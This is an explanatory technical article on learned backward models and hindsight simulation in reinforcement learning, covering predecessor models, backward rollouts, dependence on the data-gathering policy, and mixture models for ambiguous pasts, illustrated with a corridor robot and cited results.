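# Learned backward models and hindsight simulation in reinforcement learning: how reliable they are

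## What backward models are and what they are used for

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, a backward model is a learned model that takes the program's current situation and predicts the one just before it. Most learned models of an environment instead predict what will happen next. Researchers use backward models to speed up learning, to produce artificial training data, and to infer what a person wanted from the state in which they left a room. A related practice, hindsight simulation, judges an earlier action using an outcome that is already known or that a model has simulated. All of these uses rely on inferences about events that may not have been recorded, and a learned model can get those events wrong.

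### Learning from real and imagined experience

For example, a robot might drive along a corridor of seven cells, numbered from left to right, with a charging dock in cell 5. At every step it moves one cell left or right. It earns a reward of 1 when it enters the dock and 0 for any other move, and after charging it drives off again.

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines the standard terms, which the corridor illustrates. The agent is the program that controls the robot. The state, $s$, is the cell the robot occupies, and an action, $a$, is a move. A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards that results when the agent follows a policy. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, with a discount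 factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there. If the robot always moves right, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and we count only the first arrival at the dock, then cell 4 has a value of 1, cell 3 a value of 0.9 and cell 2 a value of 0.81.

The agent has to estimate these values from experience. Q-learning, one common method, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows action $a$ in state $s$. After each move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it makes a correction:

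$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The estimate for the earlier state moves towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the later state, so information about rewards moves backward in time, one step per update. When the robot first reaches the dock, only the estimate for moving right from cell 4 changes. The estimate for cell 3 stays at zero until the robot next drives from 3 to 4.

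Steps in the real environment are slow, and on a physical machine mistakes are expensive. The usual remedy, reviewed in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022), is to learn a model of the environment from the steps already taken and let the agent practise inside it. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990 is the template for much of this work. After each real step, a Dyna agent updates its estimates and stores the step in its model. Then, a fixed number of times, it picks a state and an action from earlier experience, gets the reward and next state from the model, and applies the same update to this imagined step.

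Picking imagined steps at random wastes most of the effort. Just after the first visit to the dock, an imagined step from cell 1 to cell 2 changes nothing, because the estimates for both cells are still zero. The useful step is the one into cell 4. To find it, the agent needs the predecessors of cell 4, which are the states from which one step leads there.

### Four models from one record

Recorded transitions are enough to train four different models. Each transition consists of a state $s$, an action $a$ and the next state $s'$. The models differ only in which parts of the transition they take as input and which part they predict.

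| Model | Notation | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Forward model | $p(s' \mid s, a)$ | The robot is in cell 3 and moves right, so it will be in cell 4. |
| Backward model | $p(s \mid s', a)$ | The robot is in cell 4 and has just moved right, so it was in cell 3. |
| Backward policy | $p(a \mid s')$ | The robot is in cell 4, so it has probably just moved right. |
| Inverse dynamics model | $p(a \mid s, s')$ | The robot was in cell 3 and is now in cell 4, so it moved right. |

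Three of the rows look trivial because moves in this corridor never fail, but the backward policy is still uncertain because the robot could have entered cell 4 from either side. The best it can do is give each possibility a probability, which depends on how the robot usually moves as well as on the layout of the corridor. A backward policy estimates which action was already taken and, despite its name, does not select actions.

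Outside a toy corridor, the previous state is often uncertain too. *Forward-Backward Reinforcement Learning* (Edwards et al., 2018) gives the example of an agent next to a wall, which may have just stepped there or may have already been there and bumped into the wall. Many backward models therefore output a probability distribution instead of a single state. The model in *Bidirectional Model-based Policy Optimization* (Lai, Shen et al., 2020) outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve over previous states.

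Researchers do not use these names consistently. *Σ-LeWM* (Zu, Przystupa and colleagues, 2026) defines forward, backward and inverse dynamics as the table does. Its system compresses what a robot observes into a short numerical code. The backward and inverse models help to shape that code during training, and the robot then plans with the forward model alone. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (2020) calls the forward model a "successor model" and the backward model a "predecessor model". *Recall Traces* (Goyal, Brakel and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "backtracking model" for a model that predicts the previous state and the previous action together. It consists of a backward policy and a "state generator", which is a backward model. *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment* (Chelu, Precup and van Hasselt, 2020) uses "backward model"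 both for a model that predicts the state and action jointly and for one that takes the action as given.

The term "inverse dynamics" can mislead because it is used in two senses. For Zu and colleagues, and in the earlier work that Edwards and colleagues contrast with their own, it concerns what happened between two known states. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) uses "inverse environment dynamics" for $p(s \mid s', a)$, which is a backward model, and "inverse policy" for the backward policy. A reader who confuses the two senses will misjudge what a system can do, because an inverse dynamics model in the table's sense needs both states as input and so can infer a missing action but cannot reconstruct a missing state.

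### How to build a backward rollout

A backward model reaches one step into the past. Repeated application gives a backward rollout, an imagined trajectory built in reverse. Lai and colleagues point out the practical obstacle: the backward model needs an action as input, and in reverse there is no obvious source for one. In a forward simulation the agent's current policy picks the action. In reverse, the backward policy has to fill that role. Goyal and colleagues generate their rollouts like this:

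1. Take an end state, the state in which the imagined trajectory is to finish.
2. Sample an action from the backward policy, given that state.
3. Sample a predecessor from the backward model, given that state and that action.
4. Treat the predecessor as the new current state and go back to step 2, until the rollout is as long as desired.

Suppose the end state is the dock, cell 5, and the backward policy has learned that the robot enters cell 5 by moving right 80 per cent of the time. The agent samples "right", and the backward model returns cell 4. For cell 4, the backward policy gives "right" a probability of 0.7. The agent samples "right" again, and the model returns cell 3. For cell 3, the policy gives "right" a probability of 0.6 and "left" 0.4. The agent samples "left", and the model returns cell 4. In forward order, the imagined robot started in cell 4, moved left to cell 3, then moved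 right through cell 4 into the dock.

Lindner and colleagues give the reason why this procedure samples whole pasts correctly, provided that both models are exact. If $s_0$ is the end state and the rollout goes back $T$ steps, then

$$p(s_{-T}, a_{-T}, \dots, s_{-1}, a_{-1} \mid s_0) = \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} p(a_t \mid s_{t+1}) \, p(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

The equation relies on the Markov property, which means that once the state at some moment is known, later events add no information about earlier ones. In the corridor, every backward-model factor equals 1, so the past with the detour has probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.224, and a straight drive from cell 2 has probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336.

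Some methods do not learn a backward policy. Edwards and colleagues choose actions at random, or favour those with high estimated values in the hope of steering the rollout back towards the start. Such a rollout may be a good route to the end state, but how often it is generated does not indicate how often the agent takes that route.

A backward rollout starts from a chosen end state. If the backward model is accurate, every state in the rollout has a path to that end state, so an agent that knows its goal can start the rollout there. A forward rollout starts from a state the agent has visited and may never come near a reward. The drawback of working backward is that the rollout may not trace back to the agent's real starting point. Goyal and colleagues keep their rollouts fairly short because longer ones increasingly depart from trajectories the agent could produce from that point.

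### From tables of predecessors to neural networks

Working backward from a surprising state long predates the neural versions. *Prioritized Sweeping* (Moore and Atkeson, 1993) and *Efficient Learning and Planning Within the Dyna Framework* (Peng and Williams, 1993) each present a way to focus a planning agent's computation where it is most useful. *Prioritized Sweeping / Queue-Dyna* (Kaelbling, 1996) describes the two techniques as very similar and independently developed.

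*Memory-based Reinforcement Learning*, a shorter conference paper by Moore and Atkeson, describes the steps. The agent keeps a list of each state's observed predecessors and a queue of states to update. After each real move, it puts the state it just left at the top of the queue. It then takes the top state, recomputes its value, and measures how much the value changed. Each predecessor of that state joins the queue with a priority equal to the size of the change times the estimated probability of moving from the predecessor to the state. The agent repeats these updates until the queue is empty or it reaches its computation limit. In the corridor, the first arrival at the dock changes the value of cell 4, which adds cell 3 to the queue, and updating cell 3 then adds cell 2. A single real move can therefore correct the estimates along the whole recorded route.

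Such a table lists only predecessors that the agent has actually observed. If cell 3 is on the list for cell 4, the agent has moved from 3 to 4 at least once. The table can be incomplete, and it has no entries for states the agent has never visited. This approach fails when states are camera images or continuous quantities such as joint angles, because the agent hardly ever meets exactly the same state twice. A neural network can generalise from recorded states to new ones, but for the same reason it can output a predecessor that could never have led to the current state.

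In early 2018, researchers began using neural networks instead of a table. In *Prioritized Sweeping Neural DynaQ with Multiple Predecessors, and Hippocampal Replays* (February 2018), Aubin, Khamassi and Girard trained networks to predict predecessors for a simulated rat in a maze, with separate networks for each of its four actions. The hippocampus of a resting rat replays sequences of places, sometimes in reverse, and they asked whether prioritized sweeping could explain this. In March, Edwards and colleagues generated backward rollouts from known goal states, and in April, Goyal and colleagues generated them from high-value states.

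### Three questions about an imagined past

An agent that uses a table of observed transitions at least knows that each step listed has occurred before. A learned model does not guarantee this, so we need to ask separately whether a past could have happened, how probable it is, and whether it did happen.

An imagined past could have happened if the environment permits every step and the agent had some way of reaching the first state. Anyone with a simulator can check a single step by placing the agent in the imagined predecessor, taking the action and seeing where it ends up. A backward model that proposes cell 2 as the predecessor of cell 5 fails this check. Lindner and colleagues do something similar before storing imagined transitions as training data. They rerun each action in a simulator and keep the state it actually leads to.

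The simulator cannot be used to determine how probable a trajectory is, because the straight drive to the dock and the drive with a detour both pass the check. The figures of 0.336 and 0.224 are how often each occurs among all three-step trajectories that end at the dock. They come from data and depend on the behaviour policy, which is the policy the robot followed while collecting that data. If the robot had driven differently, the figures would change.

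The straight drive is the most likely three-step past in the example, but guessing it every time would be wrong about two times in three. A model that sees only the present state can't determine which past happened unless only one past fits that state, however well it has learned the probabilities. Otherwise, separate evidence is needed, such as a log or a camera.

### The main uses

The uses of backward models and their relatives do not all need the same question answered:

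- Spreading value estimates. When the estimate for one state changes, a backward model supplies the predecessors whose estimates should change with it, as Chelu and colleagues describe. In the corridor, where moves never fail, an update from any possible predecessor is sound, however rarely the robot comes that way.
- Making training data. Goyal and colleagues train a policy to imitate backward rollouts that end in high-value states, and Lai and colleagues train one on backward and forward rollouts together. The imagined steps have to be possible, or the policy learns moves that do not work.
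- Labelling recordings. A video shows a sequence of states but not the commands behind them, and an inverse dynamics model can fill in the actions. Here the aim is to recover what did happen.
- Inferring what a person wanted. Lindner and colleagues simulate how someone must have acted to bring about the observed state, and estimate the person's goals from that. The inference depends on which pasts are probable.
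- Judging actions by their outcomes. Pignatelli and colleagues stress how hard it is to tell a lucky result from the result of a good decision; hindsight methods use a known or simulated outcome to work out how much an earlier action contributed to it.

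## How a backward model depends on the policy that gathered its data

In the corridor, the probability of an imagined past depended on the robot's habits as well as on the layout. A forward model has to learn only the layout, but a backward model also has to learn the habits, so its correct answers change when the robot starts to drive differently. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once we know its effect, shows how the habits affect those answers.

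### The derivation

Suppose an agent follows a policy $\pi$ and spends a share $d(s)$ of its time in state $s$. To pass from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, it has to be in $s$, choose $a$ and then land in $s'$. The probability of all this is $d(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,p(s' \mid s, a)$. Dividing by the probability of arriving in $s'$ from anywhere gives the probability that an arrival in $s'$ came from $s$ by way of $a$:

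$$p(s, a \mid s') = \frac{d(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,p(s' \mid s, a)}{d(s')}$$

The forward model $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the only factor that depends on the environment alone. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ belongs to the agent. The state distribution $d(s)$ depends on where the agent starts, what it does and how the environment responds, so a new policy usually changes it. The denominator $d(s')$, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, is the sum of the numerator over every state and action that could lead to $s'$, so it also depends on the policy.

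This formula covers the previous state and action together. The backward model proper takes the action as given, and it would be convenient if that removed the policy from the formula. Chelu and colleagues show that it does not. Dividing by the backward policy $p(a \mid s')$ gives

$$p(s \mid s', a) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{p(a \mid s')} \, \frac{d(s)}{d(s')} \, p(s' \mid s, a)$$

A backward model that is given the action $a$ still depends on both $\pi(a \mid s)$ and $d(s)$. The previous state is more likely to be one the agent visits often, and one in which it often chooses $a$.

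The backward model doesn't depend on the policy when $s'$ and $a$ together leave only one possible predecessor. That predecessor has probability 1 under any policy that ever makes the move. The backward model in the corridor was simple because a robot that has just moved right into cell 4 must have been in cell 3, whatever its policy.

### One environment, two correct answers

*Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest case in which the policy matters. The same action leads to $s'$ from two different states, $s_1$ and $s_2$. Suppose the action always succeeds and the agent chooses it half the time in each state.

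Early in training, the agent spends 9 per cent of its time in $s_1$ and 1 per cent in $s_2$. Arrivals from $s_1$ then have probability 0.09 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.045, and arrivals from $s_2$ 0.01 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.005. Of all arrivals in $s'$ by this action, 90 per cent come from $s_1$ and 10 per cent from $s_2$. Later, under a new policy, the agent spends 5 per cent of its time in each state. Both products are now 0.025, so the correct split is 50/50.

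The environment is the same in both periods, so a forward model trained in either would learn that the action leads to $s'$ with certainty. A difference in action choices can have the same effect as a difference in visits. If the agent visits both states equally but takes the action nine times as often in $s_1$ as in the other, the answer is again 90/10.

### When the policy keeps changing

An agent's policy changes as it learns, so the correct backward model keeps changing too. Chelu and colleagues tested planning with the true forward model but not the true backward model, because the latter "depends on the constantly changing policy". When Aminmansour and colleagues kept retraining their models while the agent learned, some of the agents that planned backward did much worse, although the experiment does not isolate the cause.

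Old data make the problem worse. Many agents store past transitions in a replay buffer and reuse them for training. Suppose the buffer holds 10,000 arrivals in $s'$ from the early period, 9,000 of them from $s_1$, and the agent then adds 10,000 from the later period, split evenly. A model trained on the whole buffer will learn a 70/30 split (14,000 to 6,000), which matches neither the early policy's 90/10 nor the later policy's 50/50.

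Forward models also need fresh data, but for a different reason. *Rollback* (2026), which trains policies inside a learned forward model, keeps updating that model because an improving policy increasingly visits states that the original data barely cover. The old transitions still correctly show how the environment behaves, but there are too few from the new region. A backward model can have plenty of examples of arrivals in $s'$ and still learn the wrong proportions of predecessors.

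In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset, so the proportions in the data will keep reflecting the behaviour policy. If the people who recorded the data always drove the robot to the dock from the left, the backward model will learn that robots arrive from the left, even if the agent trained on that data approaches from the right.

If the behaviour policy never reached $s'$, then $d(s')$ is zero and the formula is undefined. This matters because people often want backward rollouts from goals that the agent has hardly ever reached. *Forward-Backward Reinforcement Learning* trains its backward model mostly on states near the start and uses it near the goal. To help the model generalise, the network predicts the change between two states instead of the previous state. This can produce a possible predecessor near the goal, but the data contain little information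 about how probable that predecessor is.

### Starting states and the time step

So far $d(s)$ has been a single long-run figure. In an episodic task, where the agent repeatedly starts over, the chance of being in a given state also depends on how many steps have passed. An environment and a fixed policy together form a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before. The sequence is also a Markov chain when read backward, but *Lonely passenger problem* (2025) warns that this backward chain depends heavily on where the forward chain started, as well as on the forward transition probabilities.

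Schroecker, Vecerik and Scholz (2019), in *Generative predecessor models for sample-efficient imitation learning*, and later Chelu and colleagues, write the formula for this time-reversed chain with the time step included:

$$p_t(s, a \mid s') = \frac{d_t(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,p(s' \mid s, a)}{d_{t+1}(s')}$$

Here $d_t(s)$ is the probability that the agent is in $s$ at step $t$. The correct backward distribution can change from step to step even if the policy and the environment stay fixed.

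*Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Veeriah and Whiteson, 2020) gives the example of a drone that moves at random around a ring of four locations, L1 to L4. Each move has a 1 per cent chance of failing and leaving the drone where it was. If the drone starts at L4, next to L1, and we find it at L1 after one step, it must have come from L4. If we find it at L1 after a hundred steps, it is about equally likely to have just come from L4 or from L2, on the other side, and there is a chance of roughly 1 per cent that it was already at L1 and failed to move.

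The time step stops mattering if the chain starts in its stationary distribution, which stays the same from one step to the next (*Introduction to Machine Learning*, 2024). Chelu and colleagues assume that every policy has a unique stationary distribution that the agent converges to, and they define their backward model in that limit. This assumption is often reasonable for a task that runs without interruption, but in short episodes the agent may never get close to the stationary distribution.

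Schroecker and colleagues add artificial transitions from the end of one episode to the start of the next, which turns the episodes into a single endless task. This gives starting states predecessors they never had, so a backward rollout that reaches one continues into the end of another episode. Most backward models pool transitions from all time steps and so learn an average over them. The goal-inference method of Lindner and colleagues also loses information about the starting states.

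### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to train only on recent data. Lai and colleagues train the backward policy only on recent trajectories, to make backward rollouts resemble the current policy's trajectories, but they train the backward model on all stored transitions. The formula for $p(s \mid s', a)$ shows that the backward model also depends on the policy, so their remedy is incomplete. Training the backward model on older data does harm only where several likely predecessors share the same next state and action.

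Some staleness may be tolerable. Schroecker and colleagues train a robot to imitate an expert, using a model that generates states and actions likely to lead to the ones the expert demonstrated. They keep data from several rounds of training in a short buffer and do not correct for the older policies. They found that this did not hurt final performance and greatly reduced the amount of interaction the robot needed. A buffer that reaches back to the start of training could behave differently. However, discarding old data makes estimates noisier and causes the model to forget routes the agent has stopped using.

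Another option is to gather the data with a fixed policy. Aminmansour and colleagues collected 100,000 transitions with an already trained agent that chose a random action half the time. This gives the backward model a fixed target, but the target depends on the policy that collected the data. The agent that later learns from the model has a different policy and may reach $s'$ from different states.

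Reweighting tries to correct old data instead of discarding them. Zhang and colleagues multiply the update from each recorded transition by two importance ratios. If $\mu$ is the behaviour policy and $\pi$ the policy of interest, the weight is

$$\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_\mu(s)} \times \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)}$$

In the example with two predecessors, the action ratio is 1 because the agent's choices within each state have not changed. An early transition from $s_1$ gets a weight of 0.05/0.09, or about 0.56, and one from $s_2$ gets 0.05/0.01, or 5. Nine early transitions from $s_1$ count as much as one from $s_2$, so the weighted 90/10 data give the correct 50/50 split.

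The agent can usually calculate the action ratio if it knows both policies, but it has to estimate the state ratio, because that depends on the whole environment. Zhang and colleagues use the weights to estimate quantities such as the energy a drone has used since its last charge. They prove that their method converges to the right answer if the state ratio is exact, but note that this is no longer certain with a learned ratio. In their drone experiment, they trained on a drone that moved around a symmetrical ring of four locations, in either direction with equal probability. They then used the action ratio alone to estimate the energy use of a drone that moved clockwise a tenth of the time. Both drones spend equal time at each location, so the state ratio is 1 everywhere and the experiment does not test the effect of having to estimate it.

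Even exact weights can produce noisy estimates. If the data contain only three transitions from $s_2$, half of the corrected answer depends on those three, and if there are none, reweighting cannot recover $s_2$. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review, describes the same dilemma for models of the future states a policy will reach: data from another policy lead to high bias without correction, or high variance with it.

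The noise grows with the length of the trajectory. When we multiply the one-step formulas along a backward rollout of $T$ steps, each intermediate $d$ appears once above the line and once below, and cancels:

$$p(s_{-T}, a_{-T}, \dots, s_{-1}, a_{-1} \mid s_0) = \frac{d(s_{-T})}{d(s_0)} \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The policy matters at every step of a trajectory, while the state distribution matters only at the two ends. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten recorded actions, the product of the action ratios is 1,024, and one trajectory can outweigh a thousand others. *Policy-Guided Diffusion* (2024) gives this product as the exact correction for complete trajectories from a shared starting distribution. But its generator learns by removing random noise from trajectories, and the product doesn't apply to noisy states and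 actions, so the method uses an approximation.

Finally, one can remove the policy's influence by treating every state and action as equally likely beforehand. With this uniform prior, $p(s, a \mid s')$ is proportional to $p(s' \mid s, a)$, and the example gives 50/50 under any policy. If the action worked only one time in ten from $s_2$, the answer would be about 91/9. The target now depends only on the environment, so it doesn't change when the policy does. But a state the agent rarely or never reaches gets as much weight as one it visits constantly. For continuous quantities, the prior also depends on the choice of scale, since a prior that is uniform over speed is not uniform over kinetic energy.

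The remedies leave a backward model able to answer different questions about an imagined past, even if the model fits its training data perfectly:

| Remedy | Could it have happened? | How probable is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recent data only | Yes, for routes the agent still uses | Approximately, for the current policy |
| Fixed data-gathering policy | Yes, for routes that policy took | Only for that policy |
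| Importance ratios | Yes, for routes in the data | For the chosen policy, if the ratios are right |
| Uniform prior | Only whether each step is possible, not whether the agent could have reached the first state | No answer for any actual agent |

None of the four can determine which past did happen when more than one fits.

### Which policy should the model describe?

Aminmansour and colleagues leave open how to precisely define a predecessor model when the policy keeps changing, and whether a different data-gathering policy would have produced a more useful model. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls policy dependence a "crucial disadvantage" of backward models and says it makes them harder to learn, especially when the agent is trying to improve its policy. No general answer seems to have emerged since.

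An inverse dynamics model infers actions instead of states. It is given the earlier state, so $d(s)$ drops out and $p(a \mid s, s')$ is proportional to $\pi(a \mid s)\,p(s' \mid s, a)$. *DPDP* (2026), a more recent method for offline reinforcement learning, treats its action-inferring model this way, with the behaviour policy as the prior, and then replaces that prior with a policy based on estimated values. This makes sense because the system uses the model to choose its next action, so a good action is more useful than a typical one. The same replacement would be a mistake in a model that labels old recordings, because the behaviour policy produced the recorded actions.

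## When several past states fit the same present

A robot that has just moved right into cell 4 of the corridor must have come from cell 3. Suppose, though, that a wall stands beyond cell 7 and a robot that drives into it stays where it is. A robot that is in cell 7 after trying to move right may have come from cell 6 or may have been in cell 7 already. A forward model can still predict the end cell with certainty from each starting cell, but there are two possible answers for a backward model given cell 7. *Forward-Backward Reinforcement Learning* uses its wall example to make the point that an accurate deterministic backward model can be impossible even if every action has a certain result.

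Both paths lead to the same present state, so it is impossible to tell from that state which one the robot took. More training data would not help, because it would only make the estimated proportions, such as the 90/10 split in the earlier example, more exact. Including more information in the state might help. If the state included a bump sensor reading, the two pasts would lead to different states.

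### How much ambiguity to expect

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is zero if the answer is certain and one bit if two answers are equally likely. Let $H(S)$ be the uncertainty about the earlier state and $H(S \mid S')$ the average uncertainty that remains once we know the later one. The total uncertainty about the pair is the same whichever state we learn first, so $H(S) + H(S' \mid S) = H(S') + H(S \mid S')$, and therefore

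$$H(S \mid S') = H(S) + H(S' \mid S) - H(S')$$

Suppose every episode starts in one of four cells, each equally likely, and the robot then moves to the same goal cell. The start has an entropy of 2 bits, while the move and the goal each have zero. The uncertainty about the past is therefore 2 + 0 − 0 = 2 bits, even though the robot's next cell was certain.

In a stationary chain, $H(S)$ equals $H(S')$, so the average uncertainty about the previous state equals the average uncertainty about the next one. We can make the example stationary by linking the end of each episode to the start of the next, as Schroecker and colleagues do. The robot then jumps from the goal to one of four cells at random, which adds 2 bits of uncertainty about the future to match the 2 bits about the past. Without these resets, the paths still merge, but there is no random jump to add the matching uncertainty about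 the future. So for states alone, any extra uncertainty about the past comes from merging in non-stationary data, such as separate episodes.

This balance can fail, even in stationary data, when the models also receive the action. Suppose the corridor has only two cells, with a wall at each end, and the robot tosses a coin to choose left or right. If we know only the current cell, the next and previous cells are each uncertain by 1 bit. If the forward model also receives the action the robot is about to take, the next cell is certain, because the coin toss was the only source of uncertainty. Giving the backward model the action the robot has just taken still leaves the previous cell uncertain by 1 bit. A robot that has just chosen "right" is in the right-hand cell wherever it was before, so the action adds no information to the current cell.

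These figures are averages, and the ambiguity can be far greater at a particular state. Many paths often merge at goals, which are also where people like to start backward rollouts.

The possible pasts multiply with each step back. If every state has two equally likely predecessors, going back five steps gives 32 possible trajectories, each with a probability of about 3 per cent. Several trajectories can start in the same place. If every step moves one cell left or right, the 32 trajectories start in only six cells. Schroecker and colleagues' model generates a state from several steps back in a single jump, so it has to represent all the possible starting places at once.

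### How averaging produces an impossible past

Suppose a robot has driven around a pillar and we want to know on which side. The two possible predecessors are at −1 and +1, each with probability one half, and the pillar occupies the space between them. A network that minimises squared error has to give a single number, $c$, and its expected error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(c+1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(c-1)^2 = c^2 + 1$$

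This is smallest at $c = 0$, in the middle of the pillar. A larger network or more data will only bring the prediction closer to 0.

Predicting a single bell curve, or Gaussian, instead of a number doesn't help. The Gaussian that makes the data most likely has mean 0 and variance 1. Its density is about 0.40 at 0 and 0.24 at −1 and +1, so the model gives the impossible state a higher density than either real one. Fewer than one in ten samples from it will fall within 0.1 of a real predecessor. The backward model of Lai and colleagues outputs a Gaussian, so it can make the same error wherever well-separated predecessors share the same next state and action. A Gaussian is a reasonable choice where the predecessors form one narrow cluster.

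The problem is older than neural backward models. In *Forward Models*, Jordan and Rumelhart (1992) discussed it for inverse models, which in their field compute the action needed to produce a desired result. Averaging is safe if the correct answers form a convex set, meaning that every point between two correct answers is also correct. Positions on opposite sides of a pillar don't form a convex set, because some points between them are inside the pillar.

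*Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) gives the example of a two-jointed robot arm that can reach the same point with its elbow up or down. Averaging the two sets of joint angles generally puts the hand somewhere else. In a simpler experiment, Bishop generated 1,000 points from $x = t + 0.3\sin(2\pi t)$ plus a little noise. A small network learned to predict $x$ from $t$ very well. When Bishop swapped the inputs and outputs of the same points, even a larger, carefully tuned network fitted badly, because values of $x$ near the middle correspond to three values of $t$.

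Bishop also shows why the failure can go unnoticed. Least squares recovers only the mean of the answers and their average spread around it, so it cannot distinguish answers clustered tightly at −1 and +1 from answers spread broadly around 0.

### Why agreement within an ensemble is no reassurance

A common way to detect unreliable predictions is to train several networks, called an ensemble, and measure how much they disagree, but this fails in the pillar example because the networks agree on a wrong answer. If each network learns from 1,000 examples, its prediction will be close to the average of 1,000 values that are either −1 or +1, so it will typically be within about 0.03 of zero. With 100,000 examples, the typical distance falls to about 0.003. More data therefore removes almost all of the disagreement, but the predictions are still about one unit away from the nearest state the robot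 could have been in.

*Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris, 2026) explains this by separating two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data accumulate. Aleatoric uncertainty, which includes the ambiguity of merged paths, remains even with unlimited data. Disagreement between networks that minimise squared error reflects only epistemic uncertainty. If each network also predicts a variance, the value of 1 is at least a warning, but it doesn't show that there are two separate answers.

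Kégl, Hurtado and Thomas (2021), in *Model-based micro-data reinforcement learning*, measured the effect in forward models of Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum. When a link swings past the top, its recorded angle jumps from $\pi$ to $-\pi$, so near the top the next angle may be at either extreme. They ran the same planner with different learned models and scored its reward on a scale where 0 per cent is the reward from random actions and 100 per cent is the reward from planning with the true dynamics. The planner scored 97 per cent with a mixture of ten Gaussians, 73 per cent with a single Gaussian and 72 per cent with an ensemble of single Gaussians. Each network in the ensemble was trained on a random resample of the data, but every resample contained examples from both sides of the jump.

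When Kégl and colleagues had the models predict the sines and cosines of the angles, which do not jump, the ensemble scored 99 per cent. It was a good model except where there were two separate answers. Changing the coordinates worked because the jump came from how angles are recorded, but no change of coordinates can separate two paths that have really merged.

### Models that can represent several pasts

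A mixture density network, which Bishop introduced as the remedy, outputs several Gaussians and a weight for each:

$$p(s \mid s', a) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k \, \mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$$

The network computes the weights $\alpha_k$, centres $\mu_k$ and widths $\sigma_k$ from $s'$ and $a$. For the pillar, it can put one narrow Gaussian at −1 and another at +1, each with weight 0.5. With three Gaussians, Bishop's network recovered all three branches of the reversed curve. The weights also estimate how probable each past is.

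However, mixtures require choosing the number of Gaussians, and they become harder to use as states get larger. A simple mixture treats the variables as independent within each Gaussian, so it captures the relationships between variables only if it has enough Gaussians.

The remedy in *Forward-Backward Reinforcement Learning* has a related weakness, because it predicts a separate distribution for each state variable. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, each variable is a bit that records whether a given disc is on a given pillar. Suppose a disc has just moved to the third pillar and was equally likely to have come from the first or the second. The disc's bits for those two pillars then each have an even chance of having been 1. If a rollout samples them independently, half the samples will put the disc on both pillars or on neither.

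A conditional variational autoencoder (VAE) handles such combinations by adding a hidden random variable whose different values can produce different complete predecessors. During training, a second network receives the correct answer and selects a value for the hidden variable. A penalty keeps these selections close to the distribution from which the model will later sample. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Learning Multimodal Transition Dynamics for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that early in training the penalty can outweigh the benefit of using the hidden variable. The variable then carries no information, and the model can end up predicting an average. In their example, one answer has probability 0.3 and the other 0.7, and identifying the rarer one incurs a penalty of about 1.2. They addressed the problem by no longer rewarding reductions in the penalty below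 a set minimum. Their models then learned to predict several distinct outcomes in a small grid world, but autoencoders in later comparisons did less well.

Normalizing flows, which Schroecker and colleagues use to generate predecessor states, turn random noise into a prediction through a series of reversible steps. Diffusion models start from noise and remove it gradually, and flow matching learns a continuous motion from noise to data. These methods can represent complicated distributions, but Guilhoto and colleagues argue that they have trouble with separate answers. A continuous transformation can stretch a single cloud of noise towards −1 and +1 but cannot split it, so a small amount of probability remains across the pillar. They also cite theoretical work in which such models learn the shape of each cluster well but get the clusters' relative weights wrong. A backward model with this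 fault would produce possible pasts in the wrong proportions.

Guilhoto and colleagues tested this on a task much like Bishop's reversed curve. The mixture network was clearly more accurate than flow matching on small training sets. Their accuracy converged at about 10,000 examples, although flow matching still tended to leave bridges. In another task, a hidden parameter decided which of several trajectories a system would follow. With 50 training examples, the mixture network had an error score of 86, compared with 691 for flow matching. These problems suit mixtures because they have few variables and a handful of distinct answers. Guilhoto and colleagues say that scaling mixtures to large, unstructured outputs remains an open challenge.

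### What happens when the task is to recover an earlier state

*Learning Generalizable Neural Operators for Inverse Problems* (Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues, 2025) reports a test closer to backward modelling. Burgers' equation describes a moving fluid in which diffusion and shocks wipe out detail, so many initial velocity profiles become nearly identical. The models had to recover the initial profile from a later one. Thorpe and colleagues then fed each answer into a learned forward model and measured how far the result was from the later profile the models had been given. The table shows their results beside those from Acrobot.

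| Type of model | Acrobot score, with the angle jump (Kégl and colleagues) | Burgers re-simulation error (Thorpe and colleagues) | Varied pasts for Burgers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prediction | 70% | 0.047 | No |
| Single Gaussian | 73% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ensemble of Gaussians | 72% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture | 97% | 0.33 | Yes |
| VAE | 67% | 0.080 | No |
| Normalizing flow | Not reported | 0.085 | Yes |

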